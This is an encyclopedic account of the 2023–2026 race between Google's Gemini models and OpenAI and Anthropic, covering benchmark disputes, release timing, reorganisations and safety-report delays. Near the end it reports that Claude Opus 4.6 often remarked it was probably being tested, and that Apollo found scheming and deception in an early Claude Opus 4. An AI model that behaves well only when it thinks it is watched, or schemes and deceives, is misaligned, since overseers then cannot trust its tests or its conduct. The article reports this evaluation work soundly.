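# Google Gemini's competition with OpenAI and Anthropic, and its effect on AI safety practice

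## How the lead changed hands, 2023 to 2026

Gemini is a family of AI models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The models read and write text, and most also take in images, sound and video. Google announced Gemini in 2023 to compete with GPT-4, then the strongest model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The third competitor, Anthropic, makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. All three companies build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at the time.

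The competition between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic matters to people who work on AI safety because of racing dynamics, in which competitors speed up, and may take more risk, because their rivals do. Knowing when Google was behind or ahead, and by how much, helps in judging whether Gemini set off such a race.

A flagship model is the most capable model in a company's range. For Gemini that meant Ultra or Pro until early 2026, then Argon and Carbon. Flash models are smaller, faster and cheaper. In a preview or experimental release, outsiders can use a model before the company calls it finished. General availability is the point at which the company offers it to all customers as a finished product. In a staged release, selected users get the model before the public does. One model can therefore have two or three release dates, and which company led in autumn 2026 depends on which date one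 counts.

### Ways of saying who leads

The most visible claims come from the companies. On launch day, a company publishes its model's results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The company chooses both the benchmarks and the settings. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement introduced "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 3 September, placed the same model five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and level with OpenAI's previous model. Both sets of results could be correct, because OpenAI cited tests on which Astra excelled and Artificial Analysis averaged over a different set.

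User votes are a second measure. On the website LMArena, a person types a request and picks the better of two answers from unnamed models. The site turns these votes into a ranking. Nobody can memorise the questions in advance, but the votes record only what people like in a short exchange. A voter may prefer a fluent answer to a correct one, and can hardly judge whether a model would finish a day's programming unaided.

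Artificial Analysis runs several benchmarks itself and combines the results into one score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The fifth version, launched on 27 October 2026, has nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Tests with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of the index, so that developers cannot easily train on them. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in early September, 53 at the end of that month and 57 in late October because the firm had changed the tests in between. One change, as Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in September, was to drop the science test GPQA Diamond because the best models scored too near the maximum to distinguish between them.

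Scores also depend on the effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the fifth version at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, at ten times the cost per task, so a ranking at top effort may be a poor guide for customers who will never pay for it. The firm also works with some of the companies it ranks. It helped Anthropic evaluate Claude Fable 5.1 before release, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026), and in November it launched a new benchmark jointly with Google DeepMind. These ties are not evidence of biased scores, but they are relevant when the margin is a single point.

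Models from 2023 and 2026 have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks, so comparing them requires a different method. The research group Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index for this purpose. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. It suits long-term trends better than launch-week rankings, because a new model with only a few results gets an uncertain score. A single score can also hide differences between skills, such as when a model is excellent at science but mediocre at coding.

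### The release record

The table lists each Gemini flagship beside the nearest major release from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each gap is the time from one model's first release outside Google to the next model's, except for Argon, where the gap ends at general availability.

| Gemini flagship | Release | Days since previous flagship | Nearest OpenAI release | Nearest Anthropic release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
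| 1.0 Ultra | 8 Feb 2024 | – | GPT-4 Turbo, 6 Nov 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, 4 Mar 2024 |
| 1.5 Pro | 15 Feb 2024 | 7 | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, 4 Mar 2024 |
| 2.0 Pro | 5 Feb 2025 | 356 | GPT-4.5, 27 Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 |
| 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 48 | o3, 16 Apr 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 |
| 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 238 | GPT-5.1, 12 Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 |
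| 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 93 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 |
| 4 Argon | 30 Sept 2026 (selected users), 13 Oct 2026 (everyone) | 236 | GPT-6 Astra, early Sept 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, by 30 Sept 2026 |
| 4 Carbon | 28 Oct 2026 (selected users), 10 Nov 2026 (everyone) | 28 | GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 Nov 2026 |

### Catching up, 2023 to early 2025

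OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google's management declared a code red in response, an internal alarm that moves staff and resources to meet a competitor's threat. Google's first public response was Bard, a chatbot it opened to users in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. Bard ran on older Google models. Google announced their successor, Gemini, at its developer conference on 10 May, when Gemini was still in early development.

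Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023 in three sizes. It put the middle one, Pro, into Bard and the smallest, Nano, into a phone. It held back the largest, Ultra, until February 2024, citing the need for extensive safety testing. However, it had already published Ultra's results, most prominently a score of 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics. Human experts are usually estimated to score 89.8% on the exam, and Google presented Ultra as the first model to beat them.

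The 90% score depended heavily on how Google asked the questions. The Gemini Team's technical report, *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (2023), gives results for both Ultra and GPT-4 under more than one method. In the standard method, "5-shot", the model sees five sample questions with their answers before answering the new one once. For the 90% score, the model worked through each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, the testers counted the majority answer; otherwise they used the single answer that the model rated most likely without any written reasoning.

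| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-shot, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned attempts, simple majority | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 32 reasoned attempts, with the fallback rule | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 was ahead on two of the three rows. The fallback rule raised Ultra's score by five points and left GPT-4's unchanged. Google's launch page compared Ultra's 90.0% from the bottom row with GPT-4's 86.4% from the top row. Google disclosed all this in the technical report, and choosing the method that suits one's model is not cheating, since a customer could in principle use the same method. Still, a reader of the headline would have concluded that Google had overtaken OpenAI by almost four points, when like-for-like results ranged from a 2.7-point lead for Google to a 2.7-point lead for OpenAI. The exam is no longer useful for ranking frontier models. Voss (2026), in *Claude Fable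 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, describes it as saturated, with frontier models all scoring above 88%.

A week after releasing Ultra, Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its advantage over competing models was clearer than Ultra's, because it could take in up to a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) at once, enough for several long books. This advantage did not decide the overall competition, and Google's next flagship came almost a year later. In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-4o and its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many programmers came to prefer.

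### Claims of leadership, 2025

Google then released experimental versions of two flagship models 48 days apart, Gemini 2.0 Pro on 5 February 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. It released 2.5 Pro before publishing the model card, the document that describes a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. With 2.5 Pro, Google could claim the lead without relying on its own tests. The model topped the LMArena ranking for more than six months, according to Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*.

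This was Gemini's longest lead, but it was a lead in user votes. Companies were beginning to pay most for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis counted agentic tasks and coding among Gemini's historically weak areas. Google's model may therefore not have been the best for programming in mid-2025, even though it was the best-liked chatbot model.

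Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025, 238 days after 2.5 Pro. Google called Gemini 3 its most intelligent model and state of the art in reasoning, and put it into Search the same day. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later. OpenAI, which had by then declared its own code red, released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. Google had meanwhile added Gemini 3 Deep Think, a slower and more thorough mode, and released Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December. Training a frontier model from scratch takes longer than 23 days, so both rivals must have had their models well advanced before Google's launch. A company can move a launch date by a few weeks in response to a competitor, but by then much of the model is fixed.

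### Falling behind, February to September 2026

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview on 19 February 2026, 93 days after its predecessor. In May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the next major model would come in June. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that the industry expected this to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, which never came out, for reasons covered in the next section. In early September, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) found Gemini 3.5 Pro still listed as "coming soon" on Google's website. By then Google's best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index.

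The next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, became generally available 236 days after the preview release of 3.1 Pro. Selected users first got it after 223 days. Both waits were close to the 238 days between 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, when Google mostly led the user votes, but its competitors' pace had since changed.

Google released four Flash models in 106 days: Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, 3.6 Flash on 21 July, 3.7 Flash on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September. The intervals between them shrank from 63 days to 23 and then 20. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026), written in July after three launches on one day, nevertheless described Google as having "almost looked quiet" next to Anthropic and OpenAI.

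In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis scored Gemini 3.1 Pro at 30, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 41 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 on its index as it stood at the end of September. Google's cheap Flash model had thus beaten the company's previous flagship by 11 points but still trailed OpenAI's model by 12, a gap that Gemini 4 Argon closed in one release.

Counting launches can overstate other companies' progress as well. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced its mid-priced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after only seven days, for a gain of four points. That counts as two launches in a week. A company can split one advance across several names or release a small revision as a new model, so the number of launches is a poor measure of how fast its best model is improving.

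### The return, autumn 2026

On 30 September Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Argon scored 53 on the index, equal to GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis judged that Google was again one of the top three laboratories. Google told Mills that Argon outperformed GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks. Mills also relayed a Bloomberg report that some Google employees had found the model lacking in internal use. Google called the report inaccurate. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for everyone on 13 October.

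The tie ended when Artificial Analysis moved to the fifth version of its index on 27 October. Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra 57, with Claude Opus 5.5 first at 58, and OpenAI and Anthropic held the top five places. Argon and Astra had not changed, but the new version gave weight to other kinds of work. As a result, Google seemed much closer to its rivals in the September results than in the October ones.

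Gemini 4 Carbon went to selected users the next day, 28 October, and took first place on Artificial Analysis' index with 59, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Carbon led on four of the nine tests, which together carry 45% of the index's weight. Two covered scientific work and hard academic questions, one covered factual knowledge, and one covered automating business tasks. Carbon did not lead in coding or in knowledge work as a whole, and on the firm's separate index for coding agents it came second with 59 to Opus 5.5's 62. In Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it as the company's strongest model, with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and in long tasks.

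Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Voss gives its score as 65, about five points above Carbon's. That ended Carbon's lead after twelve days, all of them within its staged release. Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses and consumers the next day, 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Counting from first outside access, Google led this index in late October and early November, but counting from general availability, it never led with Gemini 4.

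OpenAI moved past Carbon a week later with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra. That puts it at about 62, in second place in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), dated 17 November. That page lists Carbon at 60 and Opus 5.5 at 59, each a point higher than in October. On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 61 and ranked third, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

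Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, but the number of releases was again a poor guide to progress. Carbon had improved on Argon by nine points, while Neon, which Google adapted from Carbon, added only one. Neon's stronger selling point was price. At standard rates it cost $6.44 per index task against $7.76 for Carbon, while Fable 5.2 cost $26.54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. On the coding-agent index, historically a weak spot for Gemini models, Neon scored 59 and Fable 5.2 scored 58, though Fable 5.2 was run below its maximum setting.

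Google next released two voice models, Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate, on 2 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*. Neither is a flagship, and their release left Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google third, four points behind Anthropic.

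## How a rival's lead changed each company's plans

Three times between 2022 and 2026, Google or OpenAI changed its plans because a competitor had pulled ahead. Each time, the company reassigned people and computing power to catch up, then released a new model. Most of what outsiders know about these internal changes comes from leaked memos and anonymous employees, though executives have confirmed some of it.

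### Google after ChatGPT

Google declared its code red in late 2022 because it feared for its search business, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Noam Shazeer and other Google researchers had already built a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021, and Shazeer had left in frustration when the company was slow to turn it into a product, according to *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026). Because Bard ran on LaMDA at first, Google could open it to users less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

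Building a stronger model took longer and required a reorganisation. Google had built one AI laboratory, Google Brain, and bought another, the London company DeepMind, in 2014. In April 2023 it merged the two into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's cofounder. Google cofounder Sergey Brin, who had stepped back in 2019, returned to work on AI. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) describes Brin as back full-time and cites media reports that he pressed staff to work longer hours. The pressure on staff is known only from those reports.

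Gemini 1.0 came out a year after ChatGPT. Soon after the full release in early 2024, the model's image generator embarrassed Google by depicting Vikings and Nazis as Black. Kahn and colleagues trace the error to an attempt to make toxic images less likely. Google had therefore applied a safeguard badly rather than skipped one, and haste explains the error only in part, if at all.

### OpenAI after Gemini 3

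On 1 December 2025, thirteen days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo declaring a code red. Unnamed sources quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) described the memo as a call for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. The declaration was less exceptional than Invezz (2025) implies in calling red the level OpenAI reserves for existential threats. According to Kahn and colleagues, OpenAI had already used it for the Chinese company DeepSeek and for Anthropic's Claude.

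Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster and more reliable, with better personalisation and image generation, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). The ChatGPT teams were to hold daily calls, and Altman encouraged employees to switch projects temporarily if that would speed up the work, according to Invezz. He postponed advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

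These details come from leaks, but two executives confirmed the outline. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, publicly announced the new focus. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red helped the company decide what to "deprioritize" and that ChatGPT had received more resources. OpenAI planned to end the code red after eight weeks, in late January.

Most of the postponed projects were meant to make money. OpenAI had been counting on advertising and shopping to help it break even by 2030, so Altman was giving up revenue to protect the main product. No safety project appears in the leaked lists, though these may be incomplete.

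The threat was also largely commercial. Gemini's app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million that autumn, while ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Wrede (2025) points out in *Google raises AI stakes as OpenAI struggles to stay on top* that Google could put Gemini into Search and train it on its own chips. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Google overtook OpenAI in raw performance, it would destroy OpenAI's business of selling model access to developers. Altman later indicated that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

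Accounts differ on whether OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-5.2. iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red'* (2025) relays a report by The Verge, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December and moved it up to December 9. The model came out on December 11. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* says that some employees had reportedly asked for more time. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that OpenAI executives rejected the view that the model was a response to Gemini 3, and that Simo denied rushing it. Simo said that the code red had helped with the release but did not determine its date.

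OpenAI had built the model before the code red. Kahn (2025) notes in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that outside testers had used it for several weeks by launch day. If The Verge's sources were right, OpenAI brought the launch forward by at most 20 days, because the original date was also in December. According to Gizmodo, Altman told staff in the code red memo that a new reasoning model would arrive the following week. If that was GPT-5.2, OpenAI had already settled on the early date when Altman declared the code red. Simo's denial about the code red could then be accurate even if Gemini 3 had affected the schedule.

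### Google's second attempt to catch up

From the start of 2026, Google gave coding more of its researchers' time and computing power in response to coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. By April it had a coding "strike team", in which Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, were directly involved. Shao takes these details from The Wall Street Journal and The Information, not from a Google announcement. In an internal memo, Brin urged staff to close the gap in agents and turn Google's models into "primary developers" of code. He also told employees that better coding was a step towards AI that could improve itself, so the team was meant to do more than win back programmers.

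Four months later, on 5 August, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Sundar Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). The same day, news broke that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research. Alphabet is one of its founding investors.

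The reasons for the leadership changes are disputed. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports that a Google spokesperson said the Hassabis and Dean moves were unconnected, and that Google did not attribute the change to delayed models. But Pichai wrote to staff that "we have to accelerate all this work". An anonymous DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google generally responds to poor performance with a huge reorganisation and a reallocation of computing power.

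Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, cites a Semafor report that Hassabis had been handing Gemini over to Kavukcuoglu for a year. If so, the August announcement formalised a change that had begun before the missed deadlines. The announcement also cannot have contributed much to Gemini 4, because Google opened its first model, Argon, to everyone within ten weeks of it, and Hassabis had already praised Gemini 4's progress in his note to staff.

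### Why Google slipped

An anonymous engineer told Nolan that Google began falling behind in coding and agents in summer 2025, when it was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. A DeepMind employee who had worked on model training gave a similar account in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*. The two outlets may have spoken to the same people, so the accounts may not be independent. However, a Google spokesperson conceded to Nolan that the company needed to improve in coding and agents, and Gemini's test results were weak in the same areas. If these accounts are right, Google's effort to defend search and chat, which began with the first code red, left it vulnerable to rivals in coding and agents.

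The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge offers another explanation in *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*, which is that Google was not convinced by its rivals' bet on self-improving AI. Turing Post replied that Hassabis had named agents among his main research areas in the interview at issue. Brin's messages to staff in April also count against the theory, at least for 2026.

Employees also blamed burnout. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" because people felt they had to catch up. Several prominent researchers left. Shazeer had returned in 2024 in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion and become co-lead of Gemini, but he went to OpenAI in June 2026. Days later John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for predicting protein structures, announced that he was moving to Anthropic.

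Neither had publicly given a reason when Kahn wrote about them that month. Employees told Nolan that researchers were leaving because they were frustrated at being behind, rivals were making aggressive offers, and they could own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Kahn doubted that money was the main motive for these two. Current and former staff told Kahn that DeepMind was bureaucratic and highly risk-averse. Alphabet's defenders answer that a company with billions of users cannot take the risks its smaller rivals do.

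Some people left Google over a military contract. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June and cited the deal as the trigger. Anonymous sources told Axios that the deal often came up in exit interviews.

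Google denies that low morale held back its models or that many employees left over the contract. It told Axios that attrition among its AI staff was lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job at Google accept it. These figures are evidence against a mass exodus, but they are a weaker measure of the loss of senior people, since a co-lead of Gemini counts as one departure. People who left in June 2026 cannot have caused a mistake made in summer 2025, although their departure may have made the later delays worse.

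### What limits the speed of a reply

Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines, according to Nolan, while Google kept releasing Flash models. Shao reports that, according to people cited by The Wall Street Journal, this is partly because modifying a Flash model takes less computing power than modifying a Pro model, so several teams can test different ideas at once.

The newspaper also reported that Google had discarded candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash. Few customers would pay more for a slower model that was barely better, and every new Flash model raised the standard for a Pro model. By August, Google said it was already training Gemini 4. 3.5 Pro never came out, probably because it had struggled to beat Flash and would soon have had a successor.

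Customers and researchers also compete for chips, because a chip that is answering customers' requests cannot train the next flagship model at the same time. In the second quarter of 2026, Google was processing about 22 billion tokens a minute for customers who use its models through their own software, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, and it said its computing supply remained constrained. Spending more does not end the shortage quickly, because data centres take time to build. Axios reported in July that Alphabet was on track to spend $190 billion in 2026 and that its free cash flow had turned negative. In the short run, a company that raises an alarm about a rival's lead mostly has to take people and chips from its other projects.

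### Whether AI was speeding up Google's own work

AI that does more of the research itself could loosen these limits. Google's statements in autumn 2026 about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors, are hard to reconcile.

When Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, it said that long-running loops of AI agents had "further accelerated" development. In these loops, the agents repeatedly evaluated and refined the Gemini models. Shao observes that this went beyond Google's earlier examples. In May, two agents had built and played a game, and in August, three agents had helped to train a robotics model.

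A month later Google was more cautious. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, meaning that the process as a whole had not sped up significantly. It also found that AI was automating some components while humans remained involved.

The report also shows why the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of research speed. AI wrote over 75% of the laboratory's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

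In an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's recent progress and faster releases. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*, cites the Financial Times as the source of the remarks.

The statements may describe different things. Agents could have made it much quicker to refine a Flash model or adapt an existing flagship, while large training runs and human decisions still determined the overall pace. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking two months later, when Google had launched four Gemini 4 models rather than one, though that is a short time for an insignificant effect to become a major one.

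Google also had different reasons to stress each point. A finding of rapid acceleration would have raised the assessed risk in a safety report, but it would help justify spending to investors. Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* reports that in August DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's outlays. The October finding deserves more weight for the period up to Argon because it comes from a detailed safety assessment, while the November remark comes from an interview.

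## Safety testing and disclosure when models ship quickly

To save time, a company can give its own staff fewer weeks for safety tests, give outside testers late access or none, release a model before the results are complete, or publish the results after the launch. Outsiders can usually see only the publication date. A late report may mean that the company rushed its tests, or only that it hadn't finished writing up the results.

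### Where haste can affect safety

Tests take time partly because a model may fail a dangerous task at first and succeed on the thirtieth try. Google's June 2025 technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, describes giving the company's flagship model up to 50 attempts at each hacking challenge and a budget of 32 hours for each AI research task. Computers can run many such attempts at once, but work that depends on human experts is harder to speed up. For example, an outside team of specialists in biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers who used the same model to plan an operation, and each plan was then graded for feasibility.

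Outside testers' findings can affect a release only if the testers get access beforehand. Anthropic first gave Claude Opus 4.6 to the testing group Apollo Research 12 days before the model's launch in February 2026. The model's output often included remarks that it was probably being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment without substantial further experiments, and Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card but went ahead with the release.

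At Google DeepMind, an internal body called the Responsibility and Safety Council decides whether to release a model, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The council sees results from evaluators outside the development team, who keep their test questions from the developers so that nobody can train the model to pass. The public rarely learns of a model that fails such a review, but in September 2026 OpenAI said it was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra because of security issues, as Mills reports. OpenAI was in a close race with Anthropic at the time, so competitive pressure does not always override security concerns.

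### What Google had promised

In July 2023, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, which published the official text as *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", which covered "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The reports were to include safety evaluations, with tests for dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to publish them. The companies also committed to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

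Google made similar promises in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to "publicly report model or system capabilities", along with the model's limits and its suitable and unsuitable uses. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risks.

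Neither the White House passage on reports nor these Seoul clauses set a number of days. The Seoul text required the assessment, but not the report, to come before deployment.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, with benchmark results but no model card. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that the word "safety" did not appear in the announcement. Within days, Google opened the model to all free users of its Gemini app, saying it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap", according to TIME.

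On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that Google had not published the card because the release was experimental. Doshi said that Google used such releases to gather feedback, had already run safety tests, and would publish a card at the production launch. The next day, Google offered the same version to developers as a public preview, still without a card.

Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card was six pages long and lacked key results, according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished testing. On 28 April, when the public had been using the model for 34 days, Google added results on dangerous capabilities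 and a mention of unnamed outside testers.

Accounts differ on when the model was fully released. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, dates the longer technical report to late June, "months after the full version was released". But Doshi (2025), in *We’re expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*, announced general availability on 17 June and linked to the technical report in the same post. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, give the same date and say the model was unchanged from a 5 June preview. Google's date is correct for general availability, so the full report was on time by Google's definition of full release and 84 days late by its critics' definition.

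On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI published a letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The lawmakers asked Google to adopt the critics' definition of deployment, which counts a model as deployed once the public can use it. They also asked it to publish safety reports on a set timetable and to name its outside testers and the dates of their work. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the British government's AI Security Institute and other third-party testers.

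Google's distinction between a preview and a finished product is less convincing for safety than for software support, where a business may not want to depend on a model that could change next month. Someone seeking help with a cyberattack can use a preview as easily as a finished model, and this preview was open to hundreds of millions of people. The White House text refers to "public releases", with no exception for experimental ones. Google said that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which makes it hard to argue that the model fell outside the text's scope.

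The charge that Google broke its word is strongest on outside testing. In April, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, asked whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model, and Google did not answer. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* treats the late model card as a breach of the spirit of the Seoul commitments, but treats Google's failure to disclose whether governments were involved in testing as an explicit breach. In August, Google told TIME that it had given the model to the British institute only after the public release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers.

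The June report confirms that at least the main round of outside testing came late. The testers had several weeks with a version that Google released on 6 May, six weeks after the public first got access, and did not test the final version. They could send requests with the safety filters turned off, but could not inspect the model's inner workings. Google paid them and let them choose their own methods. Their findings came too late to influence the March decision to give the public access, but could still improve later versions.

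It is harder to tell whether Google also cut short its internal tests. A spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had carried out development and assurance evaluations before the release. Those evaluations cover matters such as hate speech and child safety. Google tests for more dangerous capabilities under its Frontier Safety Framework, its published policy on which capabilities to look for and what to do if it finds them. The framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Google also sets alert thresholds well below those levels. If one model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next round of tests will stay under the critical level.

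Google wrote in the model card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Its method therefore allowed it to release 2.5 Pro before completing these tests on the new model, but the published statements do not show whether it did. When Google tested 2.5 Pro, the model reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, but not the critical level. Google then had to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Users and governments learned of the alert only on 28 April.

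### How OpenAI and Anthropic compared

The table compares one flagship from each company in 2025 with one in 2026. Counting starts on the day the public could first use the model, whatever the company called the release. The OpenAI and Anthropic rows come from the companies' system cards.

| Model | Public access | Days to safety report | Outside testing reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 22 (short card), 34 (dangerous capabilities), 84 (full report) | Not in the first card; described after 84 days |
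| OpenAI o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 0 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 0 | Yes, but Apollo gave no formal assessment |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 0 | Yes |

The count for Argon uses the date of Google's safety post because the accompanying report gives only the month. GPT-5.3-Codex was a coding model, so it is less comparable to the others.

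OpenAI published its o3 card on time, on the same day that Google published its overdue one. But the evaluation group METR, which tested o3 before release, said it had done so in a relatively short time and with simple tools. Outside testing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 came early enough for the company to act on the findings. Apollo found so much scheming and deception in an early version that it advised against releasing it, and Anthropic released a later version instead.

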